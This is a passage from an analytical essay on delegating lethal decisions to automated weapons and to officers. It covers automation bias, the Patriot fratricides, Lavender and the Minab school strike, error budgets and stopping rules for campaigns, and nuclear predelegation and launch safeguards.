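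The study casts doubt on the idea that a short introductory course on AI would be enough. It does not show that such a course would be worse than none, because it compared different people and did not train anyone, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from beginners in many other ways. The study also suggests that what an army tells its operators about a system's testing can change how they respond to the system's advice.

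Neither study shows how often serving officers would miss a machine's errors. Officers know more about aircraft and the law than the average adult, but they also learn to act quickly and to trust their equipment. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, surveyed officers at two US war colleges and reported in 2023 that some would approve the use of AI-enabled weapons they did not trust. He measured their attitudes rather than their ability to find mistakes, but the result is still worrying because a supervisor's doubts don't protect anyone if he approves the attack anyway.

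### The Patriot missiles

In 2003, during the Iraq war, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot uses radar to detect and classify objects in the sky, and its operators can either decide on each attack themselves or let the system fire automatically.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and its flight path fitted the system's criteria for such missiles. The criteria were broad because the designers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide and fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

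The British inquiry found that the crew had received full training, but that the training had concentrated on recognising threats, not on identifying false alarms. The battery also lacked its normal communications with headquarters, which might have helped to identify the aircraft. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting would have been a difficult choice for a crew who thought a missile was about to hit them.

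On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre writes that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. After the loss of the Tornado, crews were keeping their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. An officer now ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending to decide afterwards whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

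In the first case, people had the power of approval and used it wrongly. In the second, they removed a restraint on the machine without understanding the consequence. A law requiring "a human in the loop" would not have saved the Tornado, because a human was already in the loop.

False alarms were also especially dangerous because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. A Defense Science Board task force, which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. If the system had misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted the system and fired at all of them would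 have been wrong nearly a third of the time, even though the system classified 99.99% of flights correctly.

John Hawley, an army psychologist who spent much of his career studying Patriot crews, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. They lose concentration, and they get little practice at the judgements they will have to make when it fails. Staying ready for the machine's mistakes becomes harder as the machine improves. Armies can put false targets into exercises and reward crews who refuse to fire at them. But this takes a lot of training, and automation is attractive partly because it seems to reduce the need for training.

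The American directive reflects a lesson from such incidents by requiring operators to understand which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The crew that shot down White seems not to have understood this. But the directive also exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they fire at objects rather than people, and a Patriot unit defending a base against missiles seems to fit that description. The exemption makes sense for defence against missiles that arrive in seconds, but it depends on the system being able to tell a missile from an aircraft with people inside.

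### A machine that decides as you would

Perhaps supervisors would do better with a machine whose decisions resembled their own. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called In the Moment to investigate this. It chose medical triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, because experienced medics can disagree and there may be no right answer to test against.

Researchers try to identify the traits that explain a person's decisions, such as how much risk a medic accepts. They then build software that decides in line with those traits. In the programme's planned evaluation, triage professionals compare decisions made by people and by software, without knowing which is which, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. The hypothesis is that people delegate more readily to a system that decides as they would.

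That would be useful to know, because a commander who shares a system's priorities may predict better what it will do in an unfamiliar case, which is what Roff and Danks mean by thick trust. The same approach might also help with proportionality, where testers have no agreed answers. But willingness to delegate shows only that people trust the system, not that it is trustworthy. Major Malinki would presumably have preferred a machine built to reflect his view of the villagers at Kafr Qasim, and that would not have made them any safer.

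Similarity can also make supervision worse, because a second check is useful only if its errors differ from those of the first. If a machine has learned to make exactly the same judgments as the officer, he will catch none of its mistakes. Its agreement will still make him more confident, as the random robot's agreement did in Holbrook's experiments.

An army that wants its supervisors to catch errors might therefore pair each machine with someone who tends to disagree with it. Few people would choose such a partner, and in triage, patients could die because of the delay. A commander who wants both a predictable subordinate and a careful check may need a different agent for each role.

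### Should states ban weapons that nobody supervises?

Two articles published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in autumn 2025 give opposite answers. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that states should prohibit weapons that operate without human supervision, but that some supervised weapons may be acceptable under strict conditions. Even a self-learning weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict might qualify. It proposes that the people involved bear responsibility collectively, a view close to Schulzke's.

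*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) defends some unsupervised weapons. It argues that a weapon extends the will of the person launching it if that person sets suitable limits on its targets and operation, and that the person remains responsible even when nobody can recall it. The article calls such systems "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading". On this view, a person can have real control by setting limits before launch, just as an artillery officer controls a shell that cannot be called back.

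The experiments weaken the case for making supervision the dividing line. If the ban is meant to ensure that somebody catches a weapon's misidentifications, Holbrook's results and the Tornado case suggest that many supervisors will miss them. But supervision can also stop a mistake from being repeated, even when the supervisor missed it the first time. Suppose a commander launches 50 drones and the first destroys a bus after mistaking it for a troop carrier. The supervisor may learn of the mistake from the burning wreck and call off the other 49. If nobody can recall them, they may all make the same mistake.

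Supervision also depends on a radio link between the weapon and its operator. A weapon that must be supervised would have to stop attacking when an enemy jams the link, and armies want autonomous weapons partly so that they can keep fighting despite jamming. CSIS argues that drones tied to their operators become nearly useless when electronic warfare cuts the connection. A government that accepted a ban on unsupervised weapons would therefore give up a major military advantage, and it would be tempted to ignore the ban during a war. Inspectors could hardly tell from a captured drone whether anyone had been supervising it.

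Limits set before launch don't depend on a supervisor who may be distracted or deferential, but automation bias can still affect the officer who sets them if software suggests the search area or the list of targets. The limits can also be badly chosen. People had set Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles in advance, and the Tornado met those criteria.

It also matters how much a limit leaves for the machine to decide. A commander may tell a weapon to attack submarines in an empty stretch of ocean for the next six hours, or to attack fighters in a town for the next six minutes. The second order covers less time and a smaller area, but it leaves the machine to decide who is a fighter, and the 95 civilians' lives depend on that decision. The commander seems to be offloading it, however carefully he limits the time and area. An officer who approves each of the classifier's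 recommendations without any information of his own also offloads the decision, even though he is formally in the loop.

The distinction between extending and offloading a person's will is therefore more useful than the one between supervised and unsupervised weapons. A ban on unsupervised weapons would prohibit the submarine hunter but allow the classifier in the town as long as somebody was watching a screen, even though the classifier is more dangerous to civilians. The Red Cross's proposal would prohibit the classifier because it targets people. The proposal also requires a human who can intervene, which would probably rule out the submarine hunter too, since radio barely works under water.

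## Do the conditions still hold when one authorisation covers many targets?

An officer who approves a strike on one building can ask who is inside. If the officer approves a list of a thousand buildings, or releases a weapon to search for targets for a week, most of the people at risk will be in places the officer never examines. Even if the agent carrying out the order is as competent as before, small chances of error add up over many strikes, and the overall risk depends heavily on whether the errors tend to happen together.

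### The same average, a different danger

If each strike has a 1% chance of hitting the wrong people and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one strike does so is about 63% over 100 strikes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and more than 99.99% over 1,000. Someone who authorises all 1,000 strikes can be practically certain that some will hit the wrong people, without knowing which.

The expected number of wrongful strikes is 10. How far a real campaign is likely to stray from 10 depends on the correlation between errors. Correlation is 0 if an error in one strike tells us nothing about the others, and 1 if all the strikes go right or wrong together. For *n* strikes, each with an error chance *p*, and a correlation *ρ* between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

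√( *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*] )

If errors are uncorrelated across strikes, the standard deviation is about 3, so most campaigns would have between 4 and 16 wrongful strikes. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 32, although the expected number of wrongful strikes is still 10.

Since a campaign can't have fewer than zero errors, such a wide spread means that most campaigns go well and a few go terribly. For example, a system might make no errors in ten campaigns out of eleven. In the eleventh, something about the place exposes a hidden flaw, and the system errs in 11% of its strikes, or 110 times. The average is 10 errors per campaign. Testers who ran thousands of trials in conditions like those of the ten good campaigns would not find the flaw.

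Copied software makes this pattern likely. As with enemy deception, whatever causes an error in one copy tends to cause it in all of them, every day, until somebody corrects it. An advantage of uniformity is that a single update can fix every copy.

Soldiers differ more from one another, but they too make the same mistakes when they depend on the same source. An outdated map misleads a careful pilot as much as a careless one. Officers of very different character will likewise attack farmers under a permissive order to treat every man in the district as a fighter. Some may refuse, as officers near Kafr Qasim did, but an army cannot count on that when the order is merely lax.

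### Who may approve a strike outside a war zone?

The United States has repeatedly changed who may approve attacks on suspected terrorists in countries where it is not openly at war. In May 2013 President Obama required senior officials from several agencies to review each person nominated as a target. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided. The target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and there had to be "near certainty" that the attack would not kill or injure civilians.

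In 2017 President Trump's administration approved general rules for each country that let commanders choose targets without sending each name to the White House. Commanders no longer had to show that the person was an imminent threat, so they could attack ordinary members of a group. Charlie Savage of the *New York Times* later reported that in some countries the rules kept the requirement of "near certainty" that women and children would be safe, but accepted "reasonable certainty" for adult male civilians. President Biden's rules of October 2022 generally required the president's approval before anyone could be added to the target list, with exceptions such as self-defence. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Trump had again given commanders more freedom to decide whom to attack.

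The records are too poor for these changes to show much as a natural experiment. The Obama administration said that 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015 killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants, and that 53 strikes in 2016 killed one. This large apparent improvement is hard to attribute to the 2013 rules because the first total combines the years before and after them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which worked mainly from local reports, also put the toll much higher, at between 380 and 801 civilians killed in strikes up to 2015.

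American strikes in Somalia rose from about 15 in 2016 to 63 in 2019. Amnesty International investigated five of them and concluded in March 2019 that they had killed 14 civilians. At the time, the US command for Africa admitted to no civilian deaths. A few weeks later it acknowledged that a 2018 strike had killed two civilians. Trump had cancelled the annual public report on strikes outside war zones, so outsiders could not calculate an official rate of civilian deaths.

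Looser rules can increase civilian deaths by making each strike more dangerous or by letting commanders carry out more strikes, each as careful as before. An inquiry into a single strike could detect only the first effect. If the chance that a strike kills a civilian stays at 1 in 50 while the number of strikes rises from 15 to 63, the expected number of strikes that kill a civilian rises from 0.3 to about 1.3.

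### Twenty seconds for each name

According to Israeli intelligence officers, one approval in Gaza covered a list of tens of thousands of people. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, described an AI system of that name that marked people as suspected militants. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) cites the *Guardian*'s figure of 37,000 potential targets.

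Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which reprints part of the article, claims that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that he and his colleagues spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The excerpt also says they knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

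Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. In 20 seconds, the officer could notice that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but would be unlikely to notice that a marked man had inherited a militant's telephone.

The officers also described how many civilian deaths the army would accept. According to a summary on the news site Nordot, the limit was 15 or 20 for a low-ranking Hamas member and as many as 100 for a commander. If those figures are right, the limit was the kind of permissive order that makes people's errors correlate, because it applied to every strike in its category, whichever officer was on duty.

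The Israeli army disputes much of this. It says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It told the *Guardian* that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that the army did not use AI to identify militants. The *Guardian*'s reporting does not settle the dispute, because it relied on the same unnamed officers as +972, which had shared their accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). But people could have made the decisions, as the army says, and taken only 20 seconds over each, as the officers claim.

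### The school in Minab

The American campaign against Iran was faster still, with US forces hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials said they used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. On that first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school beside a Revolutionary Guard base in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

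The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon had still not released its investigation in mid-October, and that advisers to Hegseth had told staff it would not be published until after the November elections. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials.

They agree that the central mistake was using outdated data. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the school stood on land that had once been part of the base, and that officers made the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that satellite pictures showed walls and a separate entrance by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. In 2019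 an analyst noted changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to the same investigation.

AI's role in the Minab school strike is not established. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes former officers and others who blame the people who build target lists over many years. They think software that compared old and new images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike. CNN's sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said the targeting platform warned users to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information.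 Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

None of these accounts claims that software mistook a school for a base. Maven may have helped put the site on the first day's list, and it cut much of the work of preparing such lists from hours to minutes. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven also gave some people a reason to check less carefully, which would be a case of automation bias. CNN's sources described people who bypassed a warning. Both could be true of different people, but the two problems would need different remedies, and only the unpublished investigation could show which mattered more.

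Either way, this kind of error could affect many targets at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of the first 1,000 targets depended on old data, and that 2% of those places had since changed their use. A single decision to skip re-verification would put six wrong targets on the list. The Pentagon had also removed a check that might have caught such errors. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Hegseth has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". He had cut the department's civilian-harm staff by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site in Minab. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether such a review would have caught the mistake.

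In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people. The finding is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". It would be easier to assess that conclusion if the Pentagon published its own conclusion.

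### Ten drones and one field

At Minab, people had approved a target for each missile, but near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, the order seems to have specified only an area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that in 2024 a swarm of ten autonomous drones attacked a field there and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people such weapons had killed. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. A manufacturer has reason to make his weapons sound effective, and the published account doesn't cover how well the drones could tell soldiers from other people.

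If the swarm kills everything in the area, what dies depends almost entirely on the choice of field, and the swarm resembles a moving minefield. If the drones classify people, having ten of them offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose a farmer is crossing the field, each drone has a 5% chance of mistaking him for a soldier, and at least six of the ten must agree before any attacks. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least six making this mistake would be about 3 in a million. If all ten run the same software and share the same view, they will all make the same mistake together, so the chance is still 5%.

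### Does systematic killing wear down restraint?

The calculations so far assume that the people in a campaign stay the same as the number of strikes rises. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that systematic killing changes them. Defenders of autonomous weapons often point out that soldiers kill unlawfully out of rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was calm and organised, and that autonomous weapons are more likely to encourage this kind of killing than to prevent it.

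Renic and Schwarz base their account on the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's reluctance to kill. In *authorisation*, people stop judging an act for themselves because someone in authority has approved it. Renic and Schwarz think a computer can acquire similar authority, because it seems neutral and its users rarely understand it. *Routinisation* divides the work into small technical tasks, so people have fewer occasions to ask whether the killing is right. In *dehumanisation*, people come to see the victims only as members of a category. Kelman thought the killers are dehumanised too, and stop acting as people with values of their own.

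Renic and Schwarz's examples include the American war in Vietnam, where commanders measured success by counting bodies and soldiers came to regard almost anyone in loose black clothing as a possible enemy. They also cite the American drone programme. Obama said in 2020 that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms to remind those involved that it was not target practice. Some of their examples come from the Nazi camps, but Renic and Schwarz say explicitly that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide. They claim that the same processes can operate in much milder forms.

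The officers' account of Lavender fits all three conditions. A general approval replaced individual judgement, the remaining task was checking that a name belonged to a man, and the people at risk were entries on a list. But on that account, commanders chose the 20 seconds and the ceiling of 15 or 20 civilians, and the software required neither. Renic and Schwarz can answer that nobody would have adopted such a routine without a machine to fill the list, which is plausible, though a single case cannot prove it.

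Defenders reply that a system can also enforce restraint. Arkin makes the boldest version of this claim, that machines could be programmed never to break the laws of war. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes it from Scharre's summary in order to dispute it. A more modest version doesn't require a machine to understand the law. When McChrystal restricted strikes on Afghan compounds, he depended on every officer to obey. Software could withhold a target on every shift until two people had examined a recent image for five minutes, and it could record how long they looked. Such a record would quickly resolve the dispute over Lavender's 20 seconds.

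Renic and Schwarz accept part of this, since they say fixed rules protect civilians because combatants' judgement so often fails. Their examples are also mostly systems whose leaders wanted more killing. Obama's reforms were a system too, with forms, committees and a standard of near certainty, but their purpose was to slow the killing down. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that search the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

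Neither side's evidence shows what systems do in general. A system applies whatever rules its owners give it, so it would enforce a limit of 20 civilian deaths as evenly as a limit of none. Its records are useful only if someone acts on them. The Pentagon has presumably kept extensive data on the strike at Minab, but members of Congress were still asking for the results more than seven months later. Renic and Schwarz seem most persuasive about the operators, who can hardly object to a target if the routine leaves them no time to think about it.

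### When every strike is proportionate

A campaign could in principle pass every legal test and still kill far too many people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the law of war treats each attack as the result of a separate decision. Officers therefore judge proportionality one attack at a time.

Suppose an army plans 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill one low-ranking fighter and two civilians, and its lawyers accept that ratio. The first hundred strikes may cripple the enemy's units. By the last hundred, the enemy may be replacing its losses within days, so killing another fighter gains the army almost nothing. If the officers keep using the value they assigned to a fighter at the start, they will approve every strike, and 2,000 civilians will die for a much smaller military gain than the army expected.

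The strikes together can also do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Cutting one power line may leave a hospital running on its generator. Destroying a fuel depot the next week may do little damage to civilians by itself, but the generator then stops for lack of fuel.

One could argue that the officers only applied the rule badly. If they reassessed each strike in light of all the earlier ones, the calculation would include both the hundredth hospital patient and the replaceable fighter. But each officer would then have to know the state of the whole campaign. An officer with 20 seconds and a fixed ceiling cannot do this, and neither can a weapon whose values for each target type were set before launch.

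States already look beyond the single strike when it helps them. When Britain joined the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, for instance, it declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack "considered as a whole". This is reasonable, since destroying one of three bridges may be useless unless the other two are destroyed too. But if a commander may combine the advantages of three strikes, he should also combine their harm. Someone would then have to add up the deaths across the campaign and judge whether the military advantage still justified them, and no rule of targeting clearly assigns that job to anyone.

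### Budgets, stopping rules and expiry dates

An *error budget* limits the total number of wrongful strikes or civilian deaths that a campaign may cause. The principal must state beforehand how many it will accept, and the standard for each strike then depends on the number of strikes. To have a 95% chance of no wrongful strike among 1,000 independent ones, an agent could err only about once in 20,000 strikes. By the rule of three, testers would need nearly 60,000 trials without a failure to show an error rate that low, so most armies would have to accept a budget above zero or attack fewer targets.

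Commanders could easily treat a budget as an allowance to be used up, but they would still have to take feasible precautions in every attack. A budget, like severe personal penalties, would also give them a reason to overlook deaths, so someone outside the command would have to count them.

A *stopping rule* suspends authority when errors reach a certain number, and is especially useful against correlated errors. Suppose an army halts if three of its first 100 strikes are wrongful. An agent with independent errors and a steady 1% error rate would trigger the rule 8% of the time. The flawed system described earlier, which errs in 11% of strikes, would trigger it 99.9% of the time, on average at about the 27th strike. The rule would prevent more than 100 wrongful strikes.

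This works only if the army learns about its mistakes quickly. At 1,000 strikes a day, the 27th strike comes after about 40 minutes. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab, which is fast by historical standards. But if each mistake took six hours to discover, the army would carry out another 250 strikes before it knew, and the flawed system would get about 27 of them wrong. An army that cannot find out sooner would have to strike more slowly, perhaps by attacking 50 targets and examining the results before it continued.

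*Renewal* means that authority lapses after a fixed time or number of strikes unless someone reviews the evidence and grants it again. Armed forces already do this with joint terminal attack controllers, whose qualifications expire. A campaign's authority could lapse every three days. Reviewers could then compare deaths so far with the forecast and check whether the remaining targets still mattered. If the same people kept renewing the authority without new information, the review would add only another signature. Biden's requirement of presidential approval would have the same weakness if the president saw only what the commanders sent him.

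Target data could also expire. According to CNN's sources, the platform used for Iran already warned people about old intelligence, but they overrode the warnings because they were in a hurry. A lock would be harder to ignore, particularly if only someone outside the targeting team could open it. Commanders would object that delay can get people killed, and they would sometimes be right. The Pentagon wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a pause after the first 50 strikes might have given Iran time to launch missiles at American bases. That is a serious objection to stopping rules at the start of a war. It is a weak objection to checking the target list, because analysts had been compiling the list for years and the school's walls had been visible from space for more than eight years before the missiles hit it.

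## What has the delegation of nuclear authority to officers shown?

An army can halt a bombing campaign after its third mistake and still prevent most of the harm. With nuclear weapons, the first mistake might destroy a city and start a wider war, so an error budget above zero makes little sense. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is also almost no record from which to estimate an error rate. Governments have still had to decide which officers should hold the weapons and what those officers may do if the head of government is dead.

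### Always and never

In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) describes two requirements for nuclear weapons, which he calls the *always/never dilemma*. The weapons must always be available to a president who orders their use, even after a devastating attack, because otherwise an enemy has a reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority.

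Keeping nuclear weapons usable in war tends to conflict with preventing their unauthorised or mistaken use. A lock that stops a thief will also stop a loyal officer who cannot reach the people who hold the code. Giving more officers the authority to fire makes it harder for an enemy to paralyse the force, but any of them might fire by mistake.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each of two officials would mistakenly order a strike in 1% of false alarms, and would be dead, out of contact or unwilling to act in 10% of real attacks.

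| Who can order a strike | Mistaken strike in a false alarm | No strike in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 1% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 0.01% | 19% |
| Either one alone | 1.99% | 1% |

Like the earlier calculations about second checks, these figures assume that failures are independent, but one missile may kill both officials if they work in the same capital.

### What Eisenhower authorised

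*Predelegation* is authority to use a weapon, granted in advance for stated emergencies. It moves a country towards the last row of the table. President Eisenhower first predelegated the use of nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, for shooting down bombers over American territory. He authorised broader instructions in May 1957 and approved them in detail in late 1959. They stayed secret for decades. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command among the officers who received the authority.

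What they could do depended on the emergency. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that gets secret documents released, describes three cases:

- Against bombers on their way to the United States, or a submarine about to fire missiles at it, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president.
- If Soviet forces attacked major American forces abroad, the commander first had to make every effort to reach the president that was "consistent with the preservation of his command". If that failed, he could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory.
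- If the Soviet Union attacked the United States itself and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack the Soviet Union.

The authority lasted only until the commander could contact the president or a successor. But a conventional attack abroad could also trigger it. Burr points out that a Soviet offensive that overwhelmed American troops in West Germany would have been enough.

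Eisenhower took care over the wording because he did not want a commander to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He expected only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and he wanted a senior Pentagon official to meet with these commanders so that they would all understand the "letter and spirit" in the same way. He thought giving the power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". In effect, he limited what his commanders could decide and made sure they knew his purpose, as armies do with platoon leaders.

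Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, although Johnson denied its existence during the 1964 election campaign. In October 1968, his advisers told him that if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Burr (2012) published the notes of the meeting in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, the national security adviser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed, and Johnson approved new orders the next day. Commanders could now make a limited response against the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

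A competent, loyal and obedient general could therefore have destroyed much of China because of a Soviet accident. The fault was in the orders, so screening the generals more carefully would not have helped. Secrecy probably made the fault harder to find, because few people were allowed to read the orders.

It is not publicly known whether predelegation still exists. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources in 1998 who said some elements remained, and Burr found no public answer in 2012.

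### The letter in the safe

In Britain, only the prime minister, or a deputy named during a crisis, can order a nuclear launch. One of the navy's four missile submarines is always on patrol, and each new prime minister writes a letter to every submarine's commander with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. Gower (2019), a rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, says in *United Kingdom* that a commander may open the letter only after a long series of checks.

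Nobody outside a small circle knows how much discretion the letters give the commander. The *Guardian* reported in 2016 that his options were said to include retaliating, sailing to Australia, joining the Americans and using his own judgement. In July 2026 Pashby asked the ministry for documents on those options, and it replied that it had none and that nobody keeps the letters once a new prime minister has replaced them (*Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, Pashby, 2026).

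An instruction to "use your own judgement" would give a naval officer perhaps the largest decision anyone has ever had to make. If told to "retaliate", the officer would have much less to decide, but he would still have to judge whether Britain's government was really gone or his radio had merely failed, and millions of lives would depend on that judgement.

British missiles have no coded locks, since a lock that needed a code from London would defeat the purpose of the letter. Britain therefore has to trust its crews. In a comment on Gower's essay, Robert Forsyth, who served in Polaris missile submarines during the cold war, wrote that he and a fellow officer had agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack, because neither wanted to start a nuclear war. Gower called this insubordination that had left a "gaping hole" in the country's security, and said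 that officers with such convictions should have resigned.

Gower is right that an elected government had set the policy and that the two men secretly changed it. But Forsyth also argued that a commander remains legally responsible for what he fires at, and that proving who sent an order does not prove that the order is lawful. The agreement probably did not weaken deterrence at the time, because the Soviet government did not know of it. However, the prime minister did not know of it either, which is a reason for concern.

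### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union divided the launch decision among several people and steps. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that in peacetime the equipment could not physically carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a "preliminary command" to enable it. The leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone. The decision probably required a conference call that included the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch.

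Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, was a back-up in case an attack killed the Soviet leadership before it could order a launch. Its rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the missile silos. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). A reserve command post could use it if the leadership had already sent the preliminary command, nuclear weapons had exploded, and the post had established that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command centre were lost.

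Sources disagree about whether the system could launch without any human approval. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) discusses interviews which suggest that it may have been able to, though some of those interviewed doubted that it was ever fully deployed. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s. They considered switching it on in a crisis and telling the adversary they had done so, to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support, and the documents indicate that the system never operated in that mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. It is not known how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had to decide against a launch.

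Feaver told the Senate that people had been able to build a launch system that operated without humans for decades, but that every generation of leaders had thought it foolhardy. Several nuclear states have since expressed the same view about AI.

### Devices that replace trust

The United States relies more than Britain does on equipment and procedure. Coded locks called Permissive Action Links keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Launch crews *authenticate* an incoming order by comparing it with secret codes, to confirm that it comes from the president or a lawful successor. Under the *two-person rule*, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each of the two must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn keys or switches that are too far apart for one person to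 reach both. A crew in a second centre normally has to do the same, so an officer trying to launch without orders would need help in both centres.

People who work with the weapons must also belong to the Personnel Reliability Program. Before certifying someone, a commander examines the person's medical and service records, security clearance and behaviour. Colleagues and supervisors must then report any change that might affect the person's reliability, such as heavy drinking, debt or a family crisis, and members must report their own problems. A commander can suspend or remove anyone at once.

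Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician who studied the programme, found that in the late 1970s and early 1980s it removed about 5,000 people a year out of somewhat more than 100,000. Drug abuse was among the most common reasons. The removals probably show both that the screening worked and that thousands of unsuitable people had been working with nuclear weapons until somebody noticed. The figures cannot show how many people the programme missed.

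The two-person rule is meant to guard against dangerously unreliable people who escape notice. If 1 person in 100 were such a person, and the air force paired people at random, both members would be unreliable in only 1 pair in 10,000. As with copied software and shared intelligence, this protection depends on one member's failure being independent of the other's.

An air force scandal in 2014 cast doubt on that assumption. Investigators looking into drug use discovered that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sending one another the answers to monthly knowledge tests. The air force suspended about 90 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews, for cheating or keeping quiet about it. All of them worked under the reliability programme. Nine commanders lost their posts.

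The pass mark was 90%, and most of the officers could probably have reached it without cheating. But their superiors used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100%. Nobody had tried to misuse a weapon, but the test scores no longer measured what they were supposed to. Officers whose job included reporting one another had also not done so, much like the soldiers in Iraq who would not report a comrade.

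Feaver calls the general problem the "paradox of control". Tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find workarounds, which their superiors may not know about. This may also have happened with coded locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the missiles' unlocking code at eight zeros until 1977 so that a missing code could not delay a launch. The air force has denied this.

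### The captain on the tower

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo and had exhausted its batteries. In the popular version of what followed, told in National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man*, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked the captain, Valentin Savitsky, out of using the torpedo.

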